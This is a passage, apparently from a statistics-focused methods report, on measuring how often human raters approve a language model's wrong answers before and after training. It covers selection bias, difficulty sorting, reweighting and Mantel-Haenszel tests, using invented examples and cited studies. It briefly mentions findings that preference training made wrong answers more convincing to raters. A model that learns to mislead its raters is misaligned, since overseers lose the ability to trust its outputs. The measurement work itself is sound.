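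Pan and Pan gave 1,000 arithmetic problems made up of linked steps to ZhipuAI's model GLM-5.3. They then gave it each problem again with one intermediate result changed, and used a program to compute the new correct answer. The model solved 515 of the original problems. It responded correctly to the change in 507 of all 1,000 problems (50.7%) and in 299 of the 515 it had solved (58.1%). Counting only the solved problems therefore raised the measured rate by 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4).

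Let $A$ be 1 if the model responds correctly to the change and 0 if not, and let $C$ be 1 if it solved the original problem. The gap between the selected and the unselected rate is then exactly

$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

The covariance is the share of problems on which the model both solves the problem and responds to the change, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated. For GLM-5.3, these shares are 29.9% and 50.7% × 51.5% = 26.1%. Dividing the 3.8-point difference by 51.5% gives a gap of 7.4 points. The identity holds regardless of why the two are related. Selection is harmless, meaning the gap disappears, if the model solves every problem or if solving a problem is unrelated to responding to the change.

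Pan and Pan then asked how much of the gap came from difficulty, using the number of steps they could change in a problem as a rough measure of it. The model solved 75% of the problems with one such step and 30% of those with eleven. Differences between groups of problems with different numbers of these steps accounted for 42.8% of the gap, about 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The other 4.2 points came from differences within the groups and were unexplained. The 42.8% is uncertain, with an interval from 27% to 69%, and a different measure of difficulty gave 26.6% on the same data.

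They warn against reading the 42.8% as the part that difficulty caused. Their measure is visibly flawed, because the model's responses to changes did not get steadily worse as problems got longer. It responded correctly in 92% of one-step problems, 32% of seven-step problems and 55% of eleven-step problems. The gap was also positive in the three other models that sometimes failed, at 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, but the two smallest gaps could be due to chance.

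The study used only arithmetic and had no raters, so the 7.4 points don't estimate anything in a rater study. It does suggest that sorting by a rough measure of difficulty may leave more than half of a selection effect in place, so the rates within difficulty levels may still be biased.

### The same identity for raters

The identity holds for any two yes-or-no facts, so it also applies to approval and wrongness:

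$$\text{false-positive rate} - \text{overall approval} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{approved}, \text{wrong})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

The proof follows from the definition of the false-positive rate, which is the share of answers that are both wrong and approved, divided by the share that are wrong. Subtracting the overall approval rate gives the covariance between wrongness and approval, divided by the share of answers that are wrong.

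In the first section's invented table of 200 questions, raters approved 55% of answers before training, 50% of answers were wrong, and 20% were both approved and wrong. The covariance is 20% − 55% × 50% = −7.5 points. Dividing by 50% gives −15 points, which equals the false-positive rate of 40% minus the approval rate of 55%. The same calculation after training gives −21 points. The covariance is usually negative because raters reject wrong answers more often than right ones. It would be positive if they found wrong answers more convincing.

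It would be tempting to read the change from −15 to −21 as a sign that raters had become more discerning. They had not, since they approved 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones both times. For two yes-or-no facts the formula simplifies to

$$\text{false-positive rate} - \text{overall approval} = P(\text{right}) \times (\text{false-positive rate} - \text{approval of right answers}).$$

The false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that raters approve, is 30 points below the approval rate for correct answers both before and after training. But accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, so the false-positive rate goes from 15 points below overall approval to 21 points below it. Overall approval is therefore a poor baseline for judging the false-positive rate when accuracy changes.

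Pan and Pan avoid selection where they can by scoring every problem, whether or not the model solved it. This works for a different measure but not for the false-positive rate, because only wrong answers can be wrongly approved.

### Approved wrong answers per question asked

Researchers can divide the number of approved wrong answers by the number of questions asked, instead of by the number of wrong answers. A question counts as 1 if the answer is wrong and the rater approves it, and as 0 otherwise. Every question has a value both before and after training, so training does not change which questions are compared. This is like comparing death rates among all babies, whatever their weight, which did show that smokers' babies died more often.

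In example A, raters approved 240 wrong answers per 1,000 questions before training and 174 after. The count fell even though the pooled rate rose, because the model gave far fewer wrong answers. In example F, the rate fell from 50% to 30%, but the count rose from 100 to 120.

Suppose that in example A training created no new mistakes, and that the 240 easy mistakes it fixed were typical easy mistakes. Raters would have approved 20% of those, or 48, so 48 of the 66 fewer approvals come from answers that are now right. The other 18 come from raters catching more of the errors that remain. Suppose also that raters approve 80% of right answers both times. The same invented data then give five different pairs of figures, depending on the question:

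| Example A, with the added assumptions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| How often do raters approve a wrong answer? | 40% | 48.3% |
| How often do they approve one on easy / hard questions? | 20% / 60% | 15% / 55% |
| How often do they approve one on both-wrong questions? | 53.3% | 48.3% |
| How often does a question end in an approved wrong answer? | 24% | 17.4% |
| How often is an approved answer wrong? | 42.9% | 25.4% |

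Only the top row gets worse. It matters most to people who rely on human checking as the last safeguard, such as an editor whose staff review a model's drafts. After training, fewer errors reach the staff, but each one is more likely to get past them. A regulator who wants to know how many people end up misled would look at the count per question. A user who has just accepted an answer would want the bottom row. A researcher who suspects that training teaches a model to mislead needs the rates by difficulty level or on both-wrong questions.

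The count per question can't replace those rates, because it can fall when accuracy improves even if raters get worse at spotting errors. In the version of example A in which raters became 5 points worse at both levels, they would still approve only 210 wrong answers after training, down from 240, although the remaining errors had become more convincing.

It also treats every question as equally important and the number of questions as fixed. In example A, 165 of the 174 approved wrong answers after training are on hard questions, where users may be least likely to discover the mistake later. And if people ask a better model more questions, the total number of approved wrong answers can rise while the number per question falls. In example A, 38% more questions would bring the total back to its level before training.

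## How should questions be sorted by difficulty?

Comparing approval rates within difficulty levels helps only if the questions are sorted well. Poor sorting can leave most of the mix effect inside the levels, or even make approval rates change when raters haven't. Researchers have to set each question's difficulty without using answers from either model they are comparing, because otherwise the sorting repeats the selection it is meant to remove.

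Example D shows how this happens. Training corrected the model's answers to 120 easy programming problems and made its answers to 120 hard ones wrong. Both before and after training, raters approved 20% of wrong answers on easy problems and 60% on hard ones. If the researchers don't know which problems are easy, they might sort them by the average accuracy of the two copies. With one answer per problem from each copy, that average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

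| Invented example D, sorted by the copies' own accuracy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither copy right (530 problems): approved / wrong | 212 / 530 (40%) | 212 / 530 (40%) |
| One copy right (240 problems): approved / wrong | 24 / 120 (20%) | 72 / 120 (60%) |
| Both copies right (230 problems): approved / wrong | none | none |

In the middle level, approval seems to triple although the raters are the same. The 120 wrong answers before training are to questions that training fixed, and the 120 after training are to questions that training broke, so the two rates share no questions. The top row is a fair comparison, but only because it consists of questions answered wrong both before and after training.

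Asking each copy many times would reduce the role of luck, but a model's accuracy also reflects its quirks. Wen and colleagues' model tended to answer "B", so sorting the reading questions by its accuracy would mostly separate those whose right answer was "B" from those whose right answer was "A".

### Levels built from the results

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, sorted 200 questions by the average accuracy of the four models under study, which gave 132 easy, 32 medium and 36 hard questions. The models answered each question ten times, using search tools. They got 82–87% right on questions where they took at most two different sequences of steps, and 41–65% where they took four or more. Mehta sorted the questions because difficulty could cause both the varied steps and the errors.

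The gaps mostly shrank within each difficulty level, and on hard questions they reversed for three of the four models. Mehta blames the scoring program, which rejected answers such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference said "Pasek & Paul". Under a different scoring rule, consistent answers were 9 to 16 points more accurate for all four models.

The sorting may also have contributed. If a model answers a question correctly all ten times, it adds 25 points to the four-model average, so the question counts as hard only if the other three models average below 20%. The hard level therefore tends to exclude questions that a consistent model got right. Mehta's scale would be sound for comparing two models that were not among the four that set it.

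Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defined difficulty by the judges' inconsistency. Two OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. Yagubyan called a task easy if its average flip rate was below 10%, and reported average flip rates of 2.9% on easy tasks and 23.6% on hard ones. The definition guarantees a gap between the two averages. A rater study would make the same mistake if it called an answer hard whenever raters disagreed about it, because each difficulty level would then contain only answers with approval rates in a certain range.

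Yagubyan's levels are still useful for deciding how many verdicts to collect. On easy tasks, the majority of three verdicts matched the majority of all 50 in 95% of cases, while hard tasks needed 15 verdicts to reach 90%. The majority of all 50 can itself be wrong.

### Measures that leave the two models out

The reading questions in the study by Wen and colleagues already have a suitable difficulty label. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) gave each question to five people, who had 40 seconds to search the passage and then five seconds to choose one of four answers. They labelled a question hard if most of the five got it wrong, which happened for 3,360 of 6,737 questions. Readers without a time limit got 89.1% of a sample of the hard questions right and 97.0% of the easy ones, so most hard questions can be answered by someone with enough time. The label was made without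 a language model, and the time pressure resembles a rater's.

Five people's answers give only a rough measure of difficulty. If all five guess among four options, at least three will be right about one time in ten, and the question will be labelled easy. A question that half of all people would get right is equally likely to be labelled easy or hard. The label also partly reflects the kind of text. Of the questions about stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, 55% are hard, compared with 26% of those about a small group of other non-fiction texts. Some of the hard questions may be much easier in the two-option form that Wen and colleagues used.

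Websites that publish programming problems often label them by difficulty. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) merged several sites' scales into three levels. For example, it classed problems from the site Kattis as introductory if they were rated below 3, interview-level from 3 to 5, and competition-level above 5. Someone with a year or two of programming experience can usually solve an introductory problem, such as counting the vowels in a piece of text. Competition problems come from the hardest school and university contests.

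These labels still put problems in a sensible order for recent models. *SEMAG* (2026) tested several ways of getting OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve APPS problems. One of them, LDB, solved 52.2% of the interview problems and 28.3% of the competition problems. SEMAG's own method solved 89.4% of the introductory problems and 80.4% of the interview problems. The main drawback is that the levels are wide. Half of the 10,000 problems are in the interview level, and a problem that one site rates as medium may be harder than a problem with the same rating on another site.

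Researchers can also ask people to rate difficulty, but single ratings are noisy. Pang and colleagues asked the untimed readers how much of the passage each question required. Agreement between readers was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.71 for their answers to the questions. The ratings hardly tracked the timed results either. Readers said that 26.1% of hard questions and 21.7% of easy ones needed at least a third of the passage. Experts might agree more, and averaging several ratings per question would help. A measurable proxy for the difficulty people expect, such as the number of carries in a sum, which Zhou and colleagues used, is more reliable.

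#### Item response theory

Item response theory, which test designers use to compare exam questions, estimates difficulty from many test-takers' answers. Here the test-takers would be other language models. In a common version, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

The model's ability is $\theta_j$ and the question's difficulty is $b_i$, both on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how sharply the chance changes around that point. With $a_i = 1$, a model one unit above the difficulty is right 73% of the time, and with $a_i = 2$ it is right 88% of the time. Multiple-choice questions usually need a third number to account for lucky guesses.

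If every model answers every question, ordering questions by the share of models that get them right gives a similar result to the formula with less work. The formula is more useful when different models have answered different questions, because it accounts for which models answered each one. Fitting it requires answers from many models, preferably dozens. The researchers should leave out the two models they are comparing, and preferably others built from the same base model, because those are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge. The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. If some models are good at geometry and bad at history while others are the reverse, a question's estimated difficulty will depend on which models are in the sample.

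#### Asking the model

Asking a model how hard each question is would take less work. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) had 38 models rate the difficulty of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell in a straight line as rated difficulty rose. Accuracy was 67%, 68%, 59% and 38% across the four quarters of problems, from those rated easiest to those rated hardest. The models could pick out the hardest problems but could barely rank the rest.

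Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. This lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, yet the models rated the altered problems slightly easier than the originals, by 0.18 points on the ten-point scale (possibly by chance). Akimitsu therefore adjusted only for the ratings of the original problems, which the passage could not have changed. The trained copy's ratings are likewise unsuitable for a rater study, because training may have changed how the model rates questions as well as how it answers them.

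### Hard to answer or hard to check

Most of these measures describe how hard a question is to answer, but raters' approval depends on how hard an answer is to check. Zhou and colleagues found that anagrams can be hard to solve and easy to check. Hendrycks and colleagues give a programming example in which the problem is to count certain pairs of ordered lists of length $m$ made from the numbers 1 to $n$. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote a program with the right sort of formulas, and they remark that it looks plausible at first glance, although it passes none of the tests. Someone who only reads the program might well approve it. But anyone can count by hand that there are three such pairs for $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, and the program prints 0.

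The APPS levels may not rank problems by how hard the wrong programs are to catch. The larger of two GPT-2 models got almost every problem wrong, but its programs passed an average of 7.4% of the tests on introductory problems, 9.1% on interview problems and 5.1% on competition problems. A wrong program that passes more tests is generally harder to catch by testing, so this model's mistakes may have been hardest to catch at the interview level. GPT-Neo's programs passed a smaller share of the tests at each higher level.

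It is safer to sort questions by how checkable they are, measured with wrong answers that the model being studied didn't write. Sorting the answers themselves by length or by the number of tests they pass would defeat the purpose, because training changes those features and may make wrong answers more convincing by doing so. Before the main study, researchers could show a separate group of raters wrong answers written by a third model and record how many they approve. For the reading questions, the share of the timed readers who picked a particular wrong option would indicate how tempting that option is, though five readers are too few to measure it well.

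Some mistakes are hard to catch even on easy questions. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the irrelevant passage cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%. Another model judged that the share of answers that followed from the stated reasoning fell only from 86% to 85%. Raters who check only whether an answer follows from its reasoning would miss most of these errors. The passage also did the most harm on the problems the models rated easiest, lowering accuracy by 18 points, compared with 6 points on those rated hardest. If raters trust answers to problems that look easy, they may approve more errors on those than on hard ones.

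### What a wide level hides

Even a sound measure of difficulty leaves differences between questions within each level. Invented example G covers only the easy questions from a study like the one in example A. Before training, the model gets 300 of them wrong, and raters approve 20% of those answers. After training, it gets 60 wrong, and raters approve 25%. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that wrong answers to easy questions became more convincing, because the model also gets those 60 questions wrong before training, and its answers to them are already harder to check than its other wrong answers.

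| Invented example G, easy level only | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that training fixed: approved / wrong | 36 / 240 (15%) | none |
| Questions wrong both times: approved / wrong | 24 / 60 (40%) | 15 / 60 (25%) |
| Whole level: approved / wrong | 60 / 300 (20%) | 15 / 60 (25%) |

Approval fell by 15 points on the same 60 questions, but it rose by 5 points for the whole level because training removed the mistakes that raters caught most easily. Pooling questions within the level therefore caused the same problem as pooling across levels.

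A finer measure of difficulty would help. Suppose researchers split the easy level in two. The easier half contains 200 of the questions that training fixed, and the harder half contains the other 40 and all 60 that stayed wrong. In the harder half, raters approve 30 of 100 wrong answers before training and 15 of 60 after it, so the approval rate falls from 30% to 25%. The measured change is now in the right direction, but it is only a third of the true fall.

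In the arithmetic study by Pan and Pan, more than half of the selection effect was within the levels. Sorting by the number of changeable steps accounted for even less of it in a smaller run with another model, DeepSeek's v4-flash, where the estimate was 21.9% and too uncertain to rule out zero. Two ways of adjusting the main run's results for the number of steps removed only 23% and 34% of the gap.

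### How many levels are enough?

In 1968 the statistician William Cochran calculated how much bias sorting removes. He considered two groups that differ on average in one background measure, such as difficulty, and supposed that researchers sort the cases into levels of equal size, compare the groups within each level and average the results with common weights. When the measure follows a bell curve and the groups differ by a small amount, the figures are:

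| Number of levels | Share of the bias removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 6 | 92% |

Five levels became a common choice because a sixth adds little. If a shift towards hard questions alone would raise the pooled rate by 10 points, sorting the questions into two levels would leave about 3.6 points of that increase, and sorting them into five would leave about 1 point.

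The calculation assumes that the outcome changes linearly with the measure, that the measure has the same spread in both groups, and that the groups differ in no other way. Cochran got broadly similar figures for several other distribution shapes. But the levels must also be about equal in size, which the three APPS levels are not, and the researchers must measure difficulty accurately. If half of the variation in their measure is noise, five levels remove only about 45% of the bias, and no number of levels can remove more than half.

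More levels also mean fewer wrong answers in each. Suppose each copy gives 120 wrong answers, raters approve about 40% of them, and each answer gets one independent verdict. The change in approval within a level then has a standard error of about 9 points with two equal levels and about 14 with five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in one level, researchers need nearly 400 wrong answers from each copy in that level, or almost 2,000 from each copy across five such levels. Mehta's medium level contained only six questions on which Meta's Llama 3.1 behaved consistently, so each question counted for a sixth of the result.

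Small samples affect the combined estimate less than the rates for single levels, as long as both copies have enough wrong answers in every level. Because researchers have the gold labels before they hire raters, they can choose equal numbers of wrong answers from each level instead of drawing at random. But after successful training, the trained copy may make only a handful of mistakes in the easiest level, too few for an equal sample. Merging that level with the next gives enough answers to compare but brings back some of the mix effect.

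## How does reweighting to a common mix work, and when does it fail?

Once researchers have sorted the questions into difficulty levels, they have two approval rates for each level, one from before training and one from after. Usually they also want a single figure for the whole study. The pooled rate is unsuitable because it weights the levels by each copy's own mix of mistakes. Reweighting, or direct standardisation, uses the same weights for both copies:

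1. Within each level, divide the approved wrong answers by all wrong answers, separately for each copy.
2. Choose a reference mix, a set of weights for the levels that add up to 100%.
3. Average each copy's level rates with those weights.
4. Subtract the earlier average from the later one.

If $r_d$ is the weight of level $d$, and $f_d$ and $f'_d$ are its false-positive rates before and after training, the result is

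$$F'_r - F_r = \sum_d r_d f'_d - \sum_d r_d f_d = \sum_d r_d\,(f'_d - f_d).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the changes at each level. In example A, approval falls by 5 points on both easy questions (20% to 15%) and hard ones (60% to 55%), so every reference mix gives a change of −5 points, whereas the pooled rate rises by 8.3 points. With equal weights, approval falls from 40% to 35%. With five sixths of the weight on hard questions, it falls from 53.3% to 48.3%.

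Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace reweighting to the actuary Neison. In December 1843 the reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing the health of English districts by average age at death. Neison objected a month later that the districts had populations of different ages, and he recalculated each average as if the district had London's age distribution. Statistical offices still adjust death rates this way. The groups need not be defined by age, and *Direct standardization method according to Robson classification for comparison of cesarean rates* applies the same formula to groups of mothers.

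A reweighted rate is hypothetical. No rater study of example A would observe 53.3% before training, and the figure is useful only for comparison with the 48.3% calculated with the same weights. *Reflection on modern methods* warns that policy makers, researchers and the public often mistake standardised death rates for real ones. The level of a reweighted rate depends on the weights. *Age standardisation* explains that a young reference population gives low mortality rates and an old one gives high rates. Similarly, a reference mix with many hard questions gives high false-positive rates for both copies.

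### When the levels disagree

In example A, every reference mix gave the same answer only because the change was the same at both levels. Invented example H has the same numbers of wrong answers as example A, but raters get better at catching easy mistakes and worse at catching hard ones.

| Invented example H | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: approved / wrong | 60 / 300 (20%) | 6 / 60 (10%) | −10 points |
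| Hard: approved / wrong | 180 / 300 (60%) | 195 / 300 (65%) | +5 points |
| Pooled | 240 / 600 (40%) | 201 / 360 (55.8%) | +15.8 points |

The change is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 5 = −2.5 points when weighted by the mix before training, which is half easy and half hard. It is ⅙ × (−10) + ⅚ × 5 = +2.5 points when weighted by the mix after training, which is one sixth easy and five sixths hard. Two researchers could therefore do correct arithmetic on the same data and disagree about whether raters had improved or got worse.

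The two changes cancel when hard questions have two thirds of the weight, which is also their average share in the two mixes. Kitagawa's formula splits a change into a rate effect and a mix effect. It uses the average mix to calculate the rate effect, so the rate effect here is zero. A reader who saw only that zero would conclude that training had not affected raters.

Katanoda, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Age Standardization in Health Statistics*, point out that the choice of reference population has no effect on the overall trend if the trends at all ages are parallel, and matters more the less parallel they are. Their example is deaths from colorectal cancer among American men aged 30 and over from 2000 to 2023. The age-standardised rate kept falling, but the decline slowed. Over the same period, the rate began rising in 2005 among men aged 30 to 54 and in 2019 among those aged 55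 to 64, while it fell steadily among older men.

The choice of reference population can also change rankings. In an analysis of breast cancer by county in South Korea, which Katanoda and colleagues cite, one area ranked first with the country's 2000 population as the reference and twelfth with its 2020 population.

A rater study has to show the approval rate at every level beside any reweighted figure. If approval moved in the same direction at every level, the reweighted change has that direction under any reference mix, and the mix affects only its size. If approval rose at some levels and fell at others, the direction of the reweighted change depends on the mix, and the study should report the difference in direction as its finding.

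### Choosing the reference mix

Six plausible reference mixes give these results with the rates of example H. The last two mixes assume, for illustration, that 80% of real users' questions are easy.

| Reference mix (example H) | Hard share | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before training | 50% | 40% | 37.5% | −2.5 |
| Mistakes after training | 83.3% | 53.3% | 55.8% | +2.5 |
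| Both copies' mistakes together | 62.5% | 45% | 44.4% | −0.6 |
| All questions asked in the study | 50% | 40% | 37.5% | −2.5 |
| Questions in expected use | 20% | 28% | 21% | −7 |
| Trained copy's mistakes in expected use | 55.6% | 42.2% | 40.6% | −1.7 |

Reweighting to the before-training mix of mistakes is like using a Laspeyres price index, which compares the cost of the old year's shopping basket at old and new prices. Reweighting to the after-training mix is like using a Paasche index, which does the same with the new year's basket. Keiding and Clayton describe how Kitagawa noticed the parallel between these indices and standardised death rates. Economists sometimes take the geometric mean of the two, called Fisher's ideal index. In example H, the ratio of the later approval rate to the earlier one is 0.94 with the before-training mix and 1.05 with the after-training mix, and the ideal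 index is 0.99. The ideal index hides the disagreement between levels as thoroughly as Kitagawa's zero does.

The after-training mix suits someone who wants to know whether raters approve the model's current kinds of mistakes more often than they did before training. It is a poor choice for comparing several trained copies, because each copy then has its own weights. Suppose raters approved a second copy's wrong answers at the same rates as in example H, 10% and 65%, but this copy still gave 300 wrong answers on easy questions. Its own mix would give −2.5 points, compared with +2.5 for the copy in the table, even though raters treat the two copies' mistakes identically.

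The mix of all questions asked avoids this, since the researchers fix it before either model answers. It is probably the easiest choice to defend in a study of whether training makes mistakes more convincing. In example H it equals the before-training mix, because the untrained copy gets 300 of 500 questions wrong at each level. But this mix can give a lot of weight to a level where the trained model hardly ever errs.

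Expected use matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, but it can mean either the mix of questions users ask or the mix of mistakes they encounter. Suppose 80% of users' questions are easy. The trained copy gets 12% of easy questions wrong and 60% of hard ones, so hard questions supply 56% of the mistakes. Approval changes by −7 points when weighted by the mix of questions and by −1.7 points when weighted by the mix of mistakes, so a study that uses either should say which.

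Carrying a result over to users also takes an extra assumption. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* notes that direct standardisation is nearly the same computation as poststratification, in which researchers reweight an unrepresentative sample to match a population. For a comparison of the two copies, the wrong answers within each level have to be comparable. For a statement about users, the study's questions within each level also have to resemble the questions that users ask. Neither assumption follows from the arithmetic. (The sampling weights of Wen and colleagues are close to poststratification, since they restore each copy's own mix.)

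*Cancer outcomes research* describes the choice of reference as a trade-off between comparability and interpretability. It gives the extreme example of standardising European cancer rates to a country where few people are over 50, which would put most of the weight on ages at which Europeans rarely get cancer. Approval rates reweighted to a mix of mistakes far from any the model makes would be just as hard to interpret.

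Changing the reference mix later can also mislead. *Reflection on modern methods* reports that, with the 1940 American population as the reference, the mortality rate of Black Americans in 1995 was 1.6 times that of white Americans, the same ratio as in 1950. With the 2000 population as the reference, the 1995 ratio was 1.4. Someone who compared 1.4 with the old figure of 1.6 would have seen progress that came only from the change in weights. Researchers can prevent the same error in a rater study by publishing the reference mix before they collect any verdicts.

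### The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test

Medical statisticians often combine levels in another way. In 1954 William Cochran proposed a test for a difference between two groups across several tables of counts, and in 1959 Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, apparently unaware of it, published nearly the same test along with an estimate of a common odds ratio. For a rater study, let $A_d$ and $B_d$ be the numbers of the trained copy's wrong answers in level $d$ that raters approve and reject, let $C_d$ and $D_d$ be the same numbers for the untrained copy, and let $N_d$ be the total of all four. The pooled odds ratio is

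$$\text{OR}_{MH} = \frac{\sum_d A_d D_d / N_d}{\sum_d B_d C_d / N_d}.$$

In example A this is (6 + 33) / (8.5 + 40.5) = 0.80, which lies between the odds ratios of 0.71 for easy questions and 0.81 for hard ones. Ignoring difficulty gives an odds ratio of 1.40, which is on the wrong side of 1.

The test compares the number of the trained copy's wrong answers that raters approved with the number expected if training made no difference within each difficulty level. In example A, raters approved 69 of the 360 wrong answers on easy questions. The trained copy gave 60 of those 360, so about 11.5 of its answers would be expected to be approved, and 9 were. On hard questions, the expected number was 172.5 and the actual number was 165. The total is 10 below expectation. Chance alone would typically produce a deviation of about 6.7, so the fall is not statistically significant (p is about 0.13).

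Keiding and Clayton recount that Cochran considered adding up a separate chi-squared statistic for each table, but judged this a poor method because it ignores the direction of each difference and so can miss one that is small but consistent. His own test adds the signed differences, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. In example H, the trained copy has 5 fewer approvals than expected on easy questions and 7.5 more on hard ones. The sum is only 2.5 and the odds ratio is 1.06, so the test detects no difference, although approval changed at both levels.

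The test also has an implicit reference mix. Algebraically, it averages the changes in approval rate with weights $n_d n'_d / (n_d + n'_d)$, where $n_d$ and $n'_d$ are the two copies' numbers of wrong answers at level $d$. In example H the weights are 50 for easy questions and 150 for hard ones, a 25/75 mix, which gives a change of +1.25 points. Mantel and Haenszel distinguished weighting levels by precision from weighting them by importance, and their method roughly weights by precision. They denied that it assumes the same odds ratio at every level, but Keiding and Clayton disagree and argue that the pooled ratio is useful only if the odds ratios are roughly equal.

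Pan and Pan used the test to check whether solving an arithmetic problem was associated with responding correctly to a changed step, treating each of the four models as a level. The models' odds ratios ranged from 1.33 to 1.84, which is similar enough to make pooling reasonable, and the pooled ratio was 1.70. Leaving out the largest run lowered the test statistic from 5.19 to 2.24, which is still significant (p = 0.025).

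### Regression with question and rater effects

Logistic regression can handle questions and raters one by one instead of in levels. A simple version for wrong answers is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + \beta T + \gamma_q + \rho_r,$$

where $p$ is the probability that rater $r$ approves the answer to question $q$. $T$ is 1 for the trained copy and 0 for the untrained one, $\mu$ is a baseline, $\gamma_q$ is how easily wrong answers to that question get past raters, and $\rho_r$ is the rater's leniency. The effect of training is $\beta$, and $e^\beta$ is the odds ratio. The rater term is useful when some raters happened to judge more of one copy's answers than others did.

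The estimate of $\beta$ depends on how the regression treats $\gamma_q$. If every question has its own free $\gamma_q$, a question that only one copy got wrong contributes nothing to $\beta$, because its $\gamma_q$ can fit any approval rate. The regression then compares the copies only on questions both got wrong. More often, analysts assume that the question effects come from one normal distribution and are independent of $T$. Training breaks that assumption. In example A, many of the questions that only the untrained copy got wrong are easy, so the estimate moves part of the way back towards the misleading pooled comparison. Adding the difficulty level to the regression removes much of this shift, but not the part that comes from differences within levels.

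A single $\beta$ also forces the odds ratio to be the same at every level. Researchers can relax this with an interaction, an extra term that lets the effect of training differ by level. In example H, the changes at the two levels differ by 15 points, with a 95% interval of about ±12, so the data would support such a term. A smaller study would often fail to detect the interaction, so its absence from the final regression would be weak evidence that the effect is the same at every level.

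#### Odds ratios that move without a change in the mix

An earlier section showed that an odds ratio of 2 at each level can become 1.77 in the total even if the mix is constant. The same thing happens between questions. Take 100 invented both-wrong questions, with one verdict on each copy's answer:

| Invented example, 100 both-wrong questions | Later answer approved | Later answer rejected |
|---|---|---|
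| Earlier answer approved | 30 | 11 |
| Earlier answer rejected | 35 | 24 |

Raters approve 41 of the earlier answers and 65 of the later ones, which gives an odds ratio of 2.7. But if each question is its own stratum, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is the number of questions on which only the later answer passed (35) divided by the number on which only the earlier one did (11), or 3.2. Both figures are correct, and the mix cannot have changed, because the same questions appear before and after. A regression with question effects would estimate roughly 3.2, so a study that reports that figure will seem to have found a bigger effect than one that reports 2.7.

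Keiding and Clayton credit Simpson's 1951 paper with this observation and add that it can happen even in a randomised study. The difference in percentage points is 24 by either method. To avoid confusion, researchers can turn a regression back into percentages. They predict the chance of approval for every question with $T$ at 0 and then at 1, and average each set of predictions over the reference mix. This is direct standardisation using rates from the regression.

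### How precise the result is

If each wrong answer gets one verdict and the verdicts are independent, the variance of the reweighted change is

$$\operatorname{Var}(F'_r - F_r) = \sum_d r_d^2 \left[ \frac{f_d(1-f_d)}{n_d} + \frac{f'_d(1-f'_d)}{n'_d} \right].$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate. In example A, with equal weights, the change is −5 ± 6.4 points. This interval includes zero, so reweighting corrects the direction of the pooled result but does not establish that raters improved.

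Wen and colleagues found that raters approved about 41% of wrong answers before preference training and 65% after, on roughly 100 reading questions that both copies answered wrong. With 100 independently rated wrong answers per copy, the 95% confidence interval on the difference is about ±13 points, so the 24-point rise is clearly distinguishable from zero. If the 100 are split into four levels of 25 with the same approval rates in each, the interval within a level is about ±27 points, and the rise is no longer distinguishable from zero in any of them. The equally weighted average over the four levels still has an interval of about ±13 points. Narrowing that to ±5 would take about 720 wrong answers from each copy.

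This is a problem because readers need the level rates to judge whether to trust the average. In Pan and Pan's smaller run, which had 30 to 63 problems in each level, the interval around the share of the gap that lay between levels ran from −39% to 112%.

The formula also fails when the observed rate is at or near 0% or 100%. If raters approve none of ten wrong answers, $f(1-f)$ is zero and the formula gives no uncertainty, even though a true approval rate of 25% would produce ten rejections out of ten about one time in 18. Wilson's method gives sensible intervals for a single small rate. Pan and Pan used it for a behaviour that appeared in 5 of 50 responses, where it gives an interval of 4.3% to 21.4%.

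### Where reweighting breaks down

#### An empty level

If the trained copy gets every easy question right, it has no wrong answers there for raters to approve, so its false-positive rate on easy questions is undefined. Reweighting to any mix that includes easy questions then requires a rate the study doesn't have. That rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so if easy questions have 5% of the weight, the reweighted rate is uncertain by at most 5 points and the study can report the range. If they have half the weight, the range is 50 points, which is too wide to be useful.

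Researchers could leave the level out for both copies instead of merging it with its neighbour, and say that the result covers only the remaining levels. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test leaves the level out automatically by giving it zero weight, and a reader may not notice. A regression without an interaction relies on a stronger assumption, that the change measured on hard questions would have applied to easy ones.

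If the trained copy makes no mistakes at some level, weighting by the mix after training still works, because that level gets no weight. Demographers call an equivalent calculation indirect standardisation. In example A, if raters had approved the trained copy's mistakes at the old rates, they would have approved 20% of 60 and 60% of 300, or 192 in all. They approved 174, which is 18 fewer, or 5 percentage points of the 360 mistakes. The calculation needs only the total number of approvals after training, not the number at each level, so a reader can sometimes do it when a study has published too little for other methods. It fails if the untrained copy made no mistakes at a level where the trained copy did, because there is no old rate to apply.

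#### A few answers with large weights

A nearly empty level does more damage than an empty one because the calculation still gives a result. In another invented variant of example A, suppose the trained copy gets 300 hard questions wrong but only 6 easy ones, instead of 60. If the two levels have equal weights, each verdict on an easy mistake moves the reweighted rate by 8.3 percentage points, while each verdict on a hard one moves it by 0.17.

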